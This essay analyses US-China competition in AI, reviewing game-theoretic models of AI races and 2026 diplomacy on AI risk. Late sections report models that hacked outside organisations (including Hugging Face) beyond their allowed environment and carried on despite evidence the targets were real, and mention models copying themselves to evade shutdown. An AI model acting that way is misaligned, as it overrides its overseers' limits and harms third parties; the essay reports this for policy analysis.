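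Drexel concludes that the United States should seek decisive technical superiority, because even near-equality with an uncooperative China would set off a race to the bottom. But his recommendation addresses only part of the danger he describes. If more countries use American systems, fewer will depend on careless Chinese ones, but Chinese laboratories will still operate, and a loss of control in one of them could affect people everywhere. Fear of falling further behind might even make those laboratories hurry. Drexel himself would continue some diplomacy on AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety. His ratings therefore support the claim that rivalry affects every domain, but some much more than others, which is weaker than the claim he often comes close to making.

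### Who decides what counts as a risk

An associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that countries also compete over the definition of AI risk itself, in a China Daily essay that Inquirer reprinted as *AI's greatest risk* (2025). According to the essay, experts at one conference after another agree that AI threatens human survival, and then their countries go back to competing. The professor asks why the threat doesn't unite these countries if it is real.

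The professor argues that nobody can yet prove which AI risk is greatest, so each power promotes the definition that suits it. American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe emphasizes ethics and trustworthy AI, which builds on its experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance of the rules.

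The definitions matter because rules are based on them, and those rules burden some countries' companies more than others'. If the danger comes from very large training runs, limits on these will fall mainly on American developers, which have the most advanced chips. If it comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, restrictions will burden the Chinese companies that rely on such models to win users worldwide. If it comes from unfair or intrusive products, Europe can regulate companies that are mostly foreign.

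Drexel makes a related point from the American side, warning that talk of existential risk reduces support for the United States in developing countries. Bessent's "biggest risk" may be the clearest example, since the danger he describes is another country's success. His remark also shows how quickly the professor's picture of the United States has become outdated. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September 2026 American companies were warning about catastrophe, while Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

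The professor's argument is more convincing about ranking the risks than about the risks themselves. No experiment can show whether unemployment is worse than a small chance of extinction, but testers can measure whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, and the result doesn't depend on who finds it convenient. The professor still sees room for cooperation, and asks governments to accept that they see the risks differently and to try out competing ways of governing AI.

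### Objections to the racing argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly attack the second and fourth premises. They doubt that being first brings dominance. They suggest that a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a decisive advantage would require a large lead. Large leads are hard to keep. In 2025 AI companies generally reached only the second or third of five levels of security against theft, the fifth of which would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A country about to lose could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

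The evidence so far supports the critics of racing. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Advocates of racing can reply that small gaps today are weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the resulting rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no country would have the advantage.

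They also deny that other countries are bound to race. Writing in 2025, they saw little government investment in frontier systems, researchers still moving between countries, and companies giving away their best models. They warned that a country that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so. Part of this evidence has weakened, because the US government now openly says it is in a race it must win. But in the summer of 2026 Chinese companies were still releasing strong models for anyone to download, which does not fit well with an attempt at world domination.

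They respond to the argument that safety research needs faster progress by pointing out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

In their payoff tables, these doubts are enough to remove the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. But they chose the numbers to illustrate an ordering of payoffs, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Johnson and Bessent talk as though China is certain to race. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether American restraint would change what China does.

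### Enemies that cooperated

The Cold War arms control agreements are a counterexample, because the United States and the Soviet Union made them while each feared domination by the other. The two countries also worked together in space. The United States built the first nuclear weapon but did not go on to rule the world. Drexel himself observes that its decisive nuclear advantage was short-lived and gave way to a decades-long stalemate.

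Aschenbrenner replies that AI could break such a stalemate, because its military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The timing of the Cold War agreements gives this reply some support. The superpowers signed the main arms control treaties after both had large arsenals and neither could hope to win a nuclear war. Two governments that each still hope to win have less reason to sign. But the same history counts against Drexel's advice, because the superpowers reached their agreements when they were nearly equal, a condition he considers hazardous.

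Events in late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that rivalry rules out cooperation on every risk. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents, and he kept chip controls out of the offer (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within the previous two weeks, he had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Trump and Xi agreed to an alert system later that month. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

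A believer in pervasive rivalry could answer that governments will accept measures like an alert system because they slow nobody down. Trump gave this answer some support at the September meeting, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

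## The view that racing is self-defeating, and the models that test it

Another group of analysts accepts what advocates of racing believe about superintelligence but concludes that a race would threaten the security governments hope to gain from it. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else, its rivals would have good reason to attack before it finished, and a failure to control the system would ruin the builder too. These analysts think governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could count on the others to do the same. Several researchers have modelled the race mathematically, and their results differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would make anyone stop.

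### The racing argument turned against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They don't defend either assumption, but identify three dangers that would also follow if both were true.

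One is war, because a state that sees a rival about to gain such an advantage faces a threat to its existence and may strike the rival's data centres or chip factories while it still can. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but that would be hard because the project needs enormous data centres. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave no time for safety. Tighter security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

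Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that if the racers are right that a lead in AI would be militarily decisive, loss of control would be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would be more likely because a lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up, and researchers would then have to control systems far beyond any they had tested.

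The last danger is to the winner's own political system. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to seize power. This should worry Americans who want to race in order to defend democracy. But it may not deter the people who decide whether to race, since they might expect to be in charge.

Katzke and Futerman use these payoffs to illustrate the resulting trust dilemma, with A's payoff first:

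| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their paper prints the pairs 0, 2 and 2, 0 the other way round. Anyone who reads the row player's payoff first, as is usual, would find that restraint is always best, which contradicts their text.)

With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could survive even if inspectors missed a good deal of cheating, because both sides do so much better when they both hold back than when they both race.

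But how much A must trust B depends, as before, on how bad it is to hold back alone. In their table, holding back alone is only one point worse than a mutual race, although they also assume that states see being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If holding back alone were worth −80 instead of 0, A would have to be 91% sure that B would hold back too.

They also give an example in which a government that fears extinction still chooses to build. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would be a disaster. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A 10% risk is better than a 20% risk, so the United States goes ahead. If an agreement brought the chance of China building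 superintelligence below 10%, the same government would stop.

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would fail because inspectors would learn too much about each country's military and economy. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence alone, because a project to build it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than technology. Relying on satellites has a weakness, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also train frontier models for ordinary customers, so spotting a large data centre is not enough to tell what its owner is working on.

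### The triple risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) also lists three dangers, though slightly different ones. A country that races may lose to its rival, start a war, or lose control of what it builds.

At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, repeat its warning that the United States could provoke China into a race. They still see no clear public sign that China has joined one. They point out that the United States hasn't always acted as if it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

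They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that the trailing country would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy are unlikely to fight over it, but also unlikely to guard against losing control of it.

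A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive strike. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated that decision. Since AI capabilities are hard to measure, each side might also overestimate its own strength and expect to win. Taiwan increases the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

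Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the most serious of the three. A race rewards developers who neglect safety and makes countries more secretive. They add that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. They therefore argue that the United States should share methods for keeping AI under control even without an agreement, just as it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

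Fear of being overtaken is also the main argument for racing, so it counts against a race only if American restraint would keep China from racing. The other two dangers depend less on China's response, but they too are reasons to stop only if stopping would reduce them. The formal models are useful mainly because anyone building one has to state whether it would.

### The first model of an AI race

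Most later models of an AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

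A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

In one scenario, two teams are as hostile to each other as possible, their capabilities lie between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each takes half of the full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. If a third equally hostile team joins the original two, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

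Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the chance of disaster is also 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, and its level of precaution is its lead divided by e. Two teams that know they are equal take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety would win the race.

### Four worlds

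Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. They give two states a choice between racing and pausing, on the grounds that governments usually choose between policies and don't fine-tune a level of safety. Four quantities then determine what each state should do:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
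- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** is what each state suffers in a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. It can be larger than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** blurs the link between being ahead and winning.

If both states do the same thing, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost of 0.15 on the scale used for the gap, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer C. A winner that paused does not run this risk. A pause in this model is a delay for safety, and one of the two states still eventually gets superintelligence.

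Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. Typical estimates of the chance of extinction are around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The 15% is a reasonable guess at how dangerous experts consider advanced AI. It is a weaker guide to the difference in danger between racing and pausing, because using it that way assumes that a pause would remove all of the danger.

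They also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula somebody always wins, so σ measures how much the winner depends on luck.

The states can find themselves in one of four "worlds":

- **Preemption.** The only stable outcome is a race. This happens when C is low, and most easily when the two states are nearly level. It includes the prisoner's dilemma.
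- **Trust.** This is the trust dilemma, with mutual restraint and a mutual race both stable.
- **Safe Harmony.** C is so high that both states pause.
- **Subversion.** The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion is the least familiar. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing alone. If C is 2, racing is worth the risk for the laggard, but the frontrunner does better by staying safe because it will probably keep its lead anyway. An agreement between unequal countries may therefore fail because of the weaker one, which has less to lose from a dangerous race.

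For equal rivals, the formulas give two thresholds. At the lower one, a state stops wanting to race if its rival pauses, and at the higher one, it stops wanting to race even if its rival races.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Lower threshold for C | Higher threshold for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Stopping the race is easier when its outcome depends more on luck, because speed then helps less, and when the winner's advantage is smaller, because losing is then less bad. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments see losing control as worse than they did in 2023, which would bring a moratorium closer, but the model cannot test what governments believe.

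### A worked example

A simplified example shows where the thresholds come from. Countries A and B are equally capable. The winner gets a prize worth 1, and the loser gets 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which neither country gets the prize and each loses C. If only one country races, it wins 80% of the time.

If both hold back, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If A races alone, it wins 80% of the time, and its victory is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so it expects 0.68 − 0.12C. B has a 20% chance of a safe win but shares the risk that A creates, so it expects 0.2 − 0.12C. If both race, each expects 0.425 − 0.15C.

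Against a rival that holds back, A does better by racing if 0.68 − 0.12C is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below 1.5. Against a rival that races, A does better by racing if 0.425 − 0.15C is more than 0.2 − 0.12C, which is true when C is below 7.5. A's payoffs at three values of C show the resulting games:

| A's payoff if | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
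| only A races | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.70 + 0.18 = −0.52 |
| only B races | 0.08 | −0.28 | −1.00 |
| both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Each holds back |

The sum in the last column combines what A gains and loses by racing alone. Its chance of a safe win rises from 50% to 68%, which adds 0.18 to the 0.50 it would otherwise have had, but the expected loss from catastrophe subtracts 1.20. The gain and the loss would be equal at C = 1.5.

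So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.5 and a trust dilemma when C is between 1.5 and 7.5. Above 7.5, each side holds back whatever the other does. Within the middle range, the trust A needs falls quickly as C rises. When C is 2, A must be 73% sure that B will hold back, but when C is 4, A needs to be only 26% sure.

C measures how much worse the catastrophe is than losing, in units of the difference between winning and losing. C can therefore be below the threshold of 1.5 even if the catastrophe is human extinction. A government that considers permanent domination by a rival as bad as extinction has a C of zero, and it will race. The argument for racing depends on this belief, which Katzke and Futerman grant.

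*The Manhattan Trap* can still reach a trust dilemma because it assumes a different kind of restraint. In the illustration, somebody wins even if both countries hold back, whereas in the paper, nobody builds superintelligence and neither country dominates the other. A state that wants only to survive might value that second outcome at close to 1, well above the 0.68 it would get by racing alone at C = 0, but a state that wants to dominate would not value it so highly.

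### Two simpler models

A philosophy teacher makes a similar case in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. In the teacher's model, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a disaster, and if both build it, each has an even chance of being first. The game is a trust dilemma if the risk of disaster is high enough, and how high depends on how bad the disaster is compared with how good it is to win. The risk has to reach 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

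In this model, how bad it would be to lose matters a great deal to a country unless it knows its rival has stopped, in which case nobody will beat it.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each country choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that finishes first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is what they call a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as a trust dilemma. For example, if A − B is 1 and x is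 0.2, the threshold is c = 0.3, which could represent a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 2.

A mutual race stays stable in this model however large c becomes. Once one country accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does, so the other has no reason to hold back. The illustration has a third range, above C = 7.5, only because a country that holds back still has a 20% chance of winning safely and so preventing the catastrophe.

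Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated version, in which the countries choose each round until one succeeds. Restraint is then easier to sustain if success is unlikely in any given round and if the baseline pace brings large benefits in the meantime. Suppose a country that accelerates gains a net 0.2 if this round is the last but loses 0.05 if the race continues. It keeps to the baseline if there is a 10% chance that this round is the last, but accelerates if the chance is 50%. An agreement made while superintelligence seems distant could therefore break down as superintelligence gets closer. The agreement might break down even sooner if faster development earns more money along the way, as AI companies evidently expect.

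### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker result. Two countries are each about to deploy an AGI, and the first to do so becomes the leader. The system is safe with probability π and causes a catastrophe otherwise. A safe AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each country D. The expected payoffs are:

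- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in the same form in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following, and the size of D does not affect the country's choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose V is 1, π is 0.85, D is 10, deployment costs 0.1 and the leader takes everything. The leader expects −0.75 and the follower −1.5. Deploying is worse than having no AGI but better than letting the rival deploy, so a country deploys. If D doubles to 20, the payoffs become −2.25 and −3, and the leader is still 0.75 better off than the follower.

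Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". With D at 10, a country prefers leading to following once V passes about 0.12, but deployment is worthwhile in its own right only once V passes 1.88. The suicide region lies between these two values. A larger D raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so a worse catastrophe makes the region bigger.

Tan therefore argues that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work, because they leave the payoffs as they are. Since D has already cancelled out, governments would also have no new reason to slow down if a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, convinced them that D is larger than they thought. A warning shot could even make them race faster. If a country believes its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, it will expect deploying first to lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage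 points, a reduction that is worth more if the catastrophe would be worse.

Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race, in which waiting protects nobody. A country that doesn't launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive, so when it weighs whether to attack, the harm from a nuclear war counts only against attacking.

Tan would change the payoffs instead. Developers could post a deposit and forfeit it if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the suicide region, and he concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin. The alternative is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 48% of it.

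Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, had found something similar for companies. They added to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits. This lowers the effective enmity between the companies, so each takes more care. In their model, companies would often gain by joining such a scheme, especially when the race was dangerous. Countries would find the promise harder to believe, because if the winner dominates everyone else, as Tan assumes, nobody can make it hand over a 48% share.

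### Why the models disagree

With a 15% risk and a cost of C = 10, countries hold back in the worked example but deploy in Tan's model, mainly because the two models rest on different assumptions about the rival.

Tan compares leading with following, so someone deploys in either case. He acknowledges that his model starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues start before the race, when both countries can still choose. In their model, c also cancels out, but only if the other country has already decided to accelerate.

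It is easy to see what happens if Tan's countries can both wait. Let that be worth 0 to each, and suppose that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being the leader. Using the same numbers as before, A's payoffs are:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | −1.5 |
| **A deploys** | −0.75 | −1.125 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which A waits if B waits and deploys if B deploys. The suicide region therefore shows what a country will do once it has given up on its rival's restraint, not that a pause is impossible. A pause agreement is meant to keep countries from giving up. Tan is right that a promise alone may not be enough. He accepts that reliable monitoring would calm the race while neither side was close to deployment, but expects the country that is behind to rush once it sees the other about to finish.

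The models also differ in how a country can cheat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions if there is any enmity between them, because each can always win by being very slightly less careful than the other. Roussel and colleagues' states avoid this because luck partly determines who wins, and because each state must either pause or race and so cannot reduce its safety work slightly. A real moratorium would need a similarly clear line between pausing and racing. If a government could call its work a pause while its laboratories kept making progress, Armstrong and colleagues' model would be the better guide.

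The payoffs in Roussel and colleagues' model can also be rescaled into those of the older model, with enmity, e, equal to W/(1 + C), although the paper presents a catastrophe worse than losing as one of its additions. At W = 1 and C = 4, for example, enmity is 0.2. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore has the same effect on behaviour as less hostility between rivals, so diplomacy that reduces hostility can also improve safety.

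Tan thinks his model explains why the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. It may, but a prisoner's dilemma between governments that took the warnings lightly would also explain it, as would a trust dilemma between governments that took them seriously but didn't trust each other. All three models predict a race, but they differ on what a government would do if it could see that its rival had stopped, which has not happened yet.

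### Why the models say little about misuse or trade

All these models describe a contest to build a single powerful system, in which the danger comes from haste. This fits loss of control fairly well but fits misuse badly, because the person who does the harm is not one of the players. A terrorist can use any available AI system that is capable and has weak safeguards, whichever country came first. Governments can also reduce misuse without slowing down, for instance by having developers check who their users are, but a model can't represent this if its players choose only between fast and slow.

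Abraham and colleagues include misuse in their cost c, but they add it to loss of control and war between great powers, and apply the total whenever either country accelerates. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, treats misuse, misalignment and proliferation as risks that accumulate, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. Combining the risks makes it hard to tell which would lead the countries to negotiate.

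With trade, there is no shared catastrophe to avoid. If c is zero in Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration give each country the same payoff, half of A plus half of B. Both still want to be first, but they would gain nothing by slowing down together, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. The models also leave out most of what matters in trade, such as customers who benefit from a foreign product and companies that keep competing after a rival succeeds.

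The models include hostile use by states only as part of the winner's advantage, which is large partly because a winner could turn its AI against the loser. They take that threat as given, but governments might be able to change it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering the winner's advantage, W, from 1 to 0.7 reduces how harmful a catastrophe must be for equal rivals to sustain a pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. If countries could make each other less afraid of what a winner would do, they would find it easier to slow down to keep AI under control, even if they feared a catastrophe no more than before.

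## Loss of control: whether Washington and Beijing see the same danger

Two rival governments are unlikely to agree on preventing loss of control unless each thinks that the danger is real, that it threatens its own country as well as the other, and that avoiding it is worth a sacrifice. Most formal models of an AI race assume that both countries judge the risk of a catastrophe in the same way, but real governments may judge it differently.

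### A shared harm with a disputed source

Borders would do little to contain an AI system that had escaped its developer. It could copy itself to rented computers in several countries and break into networks in others, including countries with no AI developers of their own. In a minor case in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia could not have prevented the intrusion by regulating its own companies.

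Governments that would all suffer from a catastrophe can still disagree about how likely it is and whose laboratories would cause it. Suppose each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, and a country that slows its own developers loses 2 points but halves the chance that they cause one. The table shows how much better or worse off a government would expect to be than if neither country slowed down.

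| What the government believes | Only it slows down | Only its rival slows down | Both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's laboratories carry a 10% risk | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| Its own carry a 1% risk, its rival's 10% | −1.5 | +5 | +3.5 |
| Each country's laboratories carry a 0.1% risk | −1.95 | +0.05 | −1.9 |

(The figures simply add the two risks together, and leave out any military or commercial gain from a rival's delay.)

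A government with the first belief slows its developers whatever its rival does, because it loses 2 by slowing down and gains 5 from the lower risk. A government with the second belief thinks its own slowdown isn't worthwhile, but would accept one in exchange for its rival's. If both governments hold the second belief, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 3.5 if both slow down but could gain 5 by cheating while the other slows down, so an agreement would need strict inspection. A government with the third belief would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement unless it got something else in return, such as access to chips.

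### What experts and officials said by 2024

Prominent people in both countries were warning about loss of control well before the 2026 talks. Wasil and Durgin collected examples in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), giving priority to senior academics, experts at frontier companies, officials, and people likely to advise officials. For China, they searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence and then for related terms such as "existential risk". They followed a similar procedure for the United States.

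In China, scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. The director of a national network security laboratory warned of systems that might harm people to survive. TC260, the standards committee, told companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans or can copy or modify themselves. In the United States, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a Senate committee that loss of control could become possible within a few years. Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

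Officials tended to be more guarded than scientists. Four American senators, for example, wanted congressional committees to define AGI and work out how likely and how dangerous it was before designing a policy.

Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they describe their search as neither systematic nor comprehensive. Their collection therefore shows that some well-placed people in both countries feared loss of control, but it doesn't show that either government did. Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents from about the same time more methodically, and found that Americans discussed the danger far more than their Chinese counterparts did.

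### What Xi means by human control

By 2026 Chinese president Xi Jinping was raising the subject himself. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, he said that countries should ensure "that AI is always under human control". This drew less attention than his remarks on openness, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

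It is less clear what Xi is worried about. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has noted that people in China define "loss of control" in many different ways. The TC260 standard suggests that the meanings could range from a model escaping its developer's control by copying itself to evade shutdown, to a model escaping censorship by helping users write forbidden political material. Xi's phrase could cover either, so American negotiators could endorse it and later discover that the two sides had been discussing different problems.

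Xi also gave up nothing by saying it. Some experts took his speech to hint that China might restrict its open-weight models if they caused security problems. Restricting them would be a sacrifice, because Chinese companies use these models to win customers abroad.

### American models that entered outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Both developers paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

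The companies were able to stop their models, so these incidents were not loss of control in the full sense. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. An official who is sceptical of the risk can blame the configuration error, while one who is worried about it can point out that the models carried on despite evidence that should have stopped them.

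Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control might look like. She thinks the United States can influence China by being honest about what it has observed and how it is responding. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and then take questions from the Chinese side.

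But the incidents may have persuaded Beijing only that American laboratories are dangerous. Around the beginning of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many people read as a list of Chinese conditions for the talks. In it, CCTV asked whether Washington shouldn't investigate its own companies and have them audited by outsiders before asking China to restrict its models.

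American officials have the opposite worry. On 20 November Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Neither side has strong evidence. Companies that disclose accidents look less safe than those that hide or fail to notice them. A model that carries out a cyberattack on a hacker's instructions is dangerous but still under human control.

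### The talks from Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, Trump told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said only that they were the guardrails "that we talk about all the time", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026).

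Reports differed on whether this amounted to an agreement. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. The Next Web treated Trump's remarks as more a procedural signal than a policy announcement. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. The most specific result was Bessent's promise of a protocol to keep advanced models away from terrorists.

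By mid-September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi arrived in Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the economic and trade talks as candid and constructive.

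Xi's state visit ended on Friday 25 September. That afternoon, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a modest one, under which the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents.

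The two governments published almost the same text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and the State Council in November.

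CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts hoped its working groups would keep disputes from escalating. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose, telling an audience in New York that it would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But he also warned that their interests would not always coincide, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. China's public summary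 listed none of these topics.

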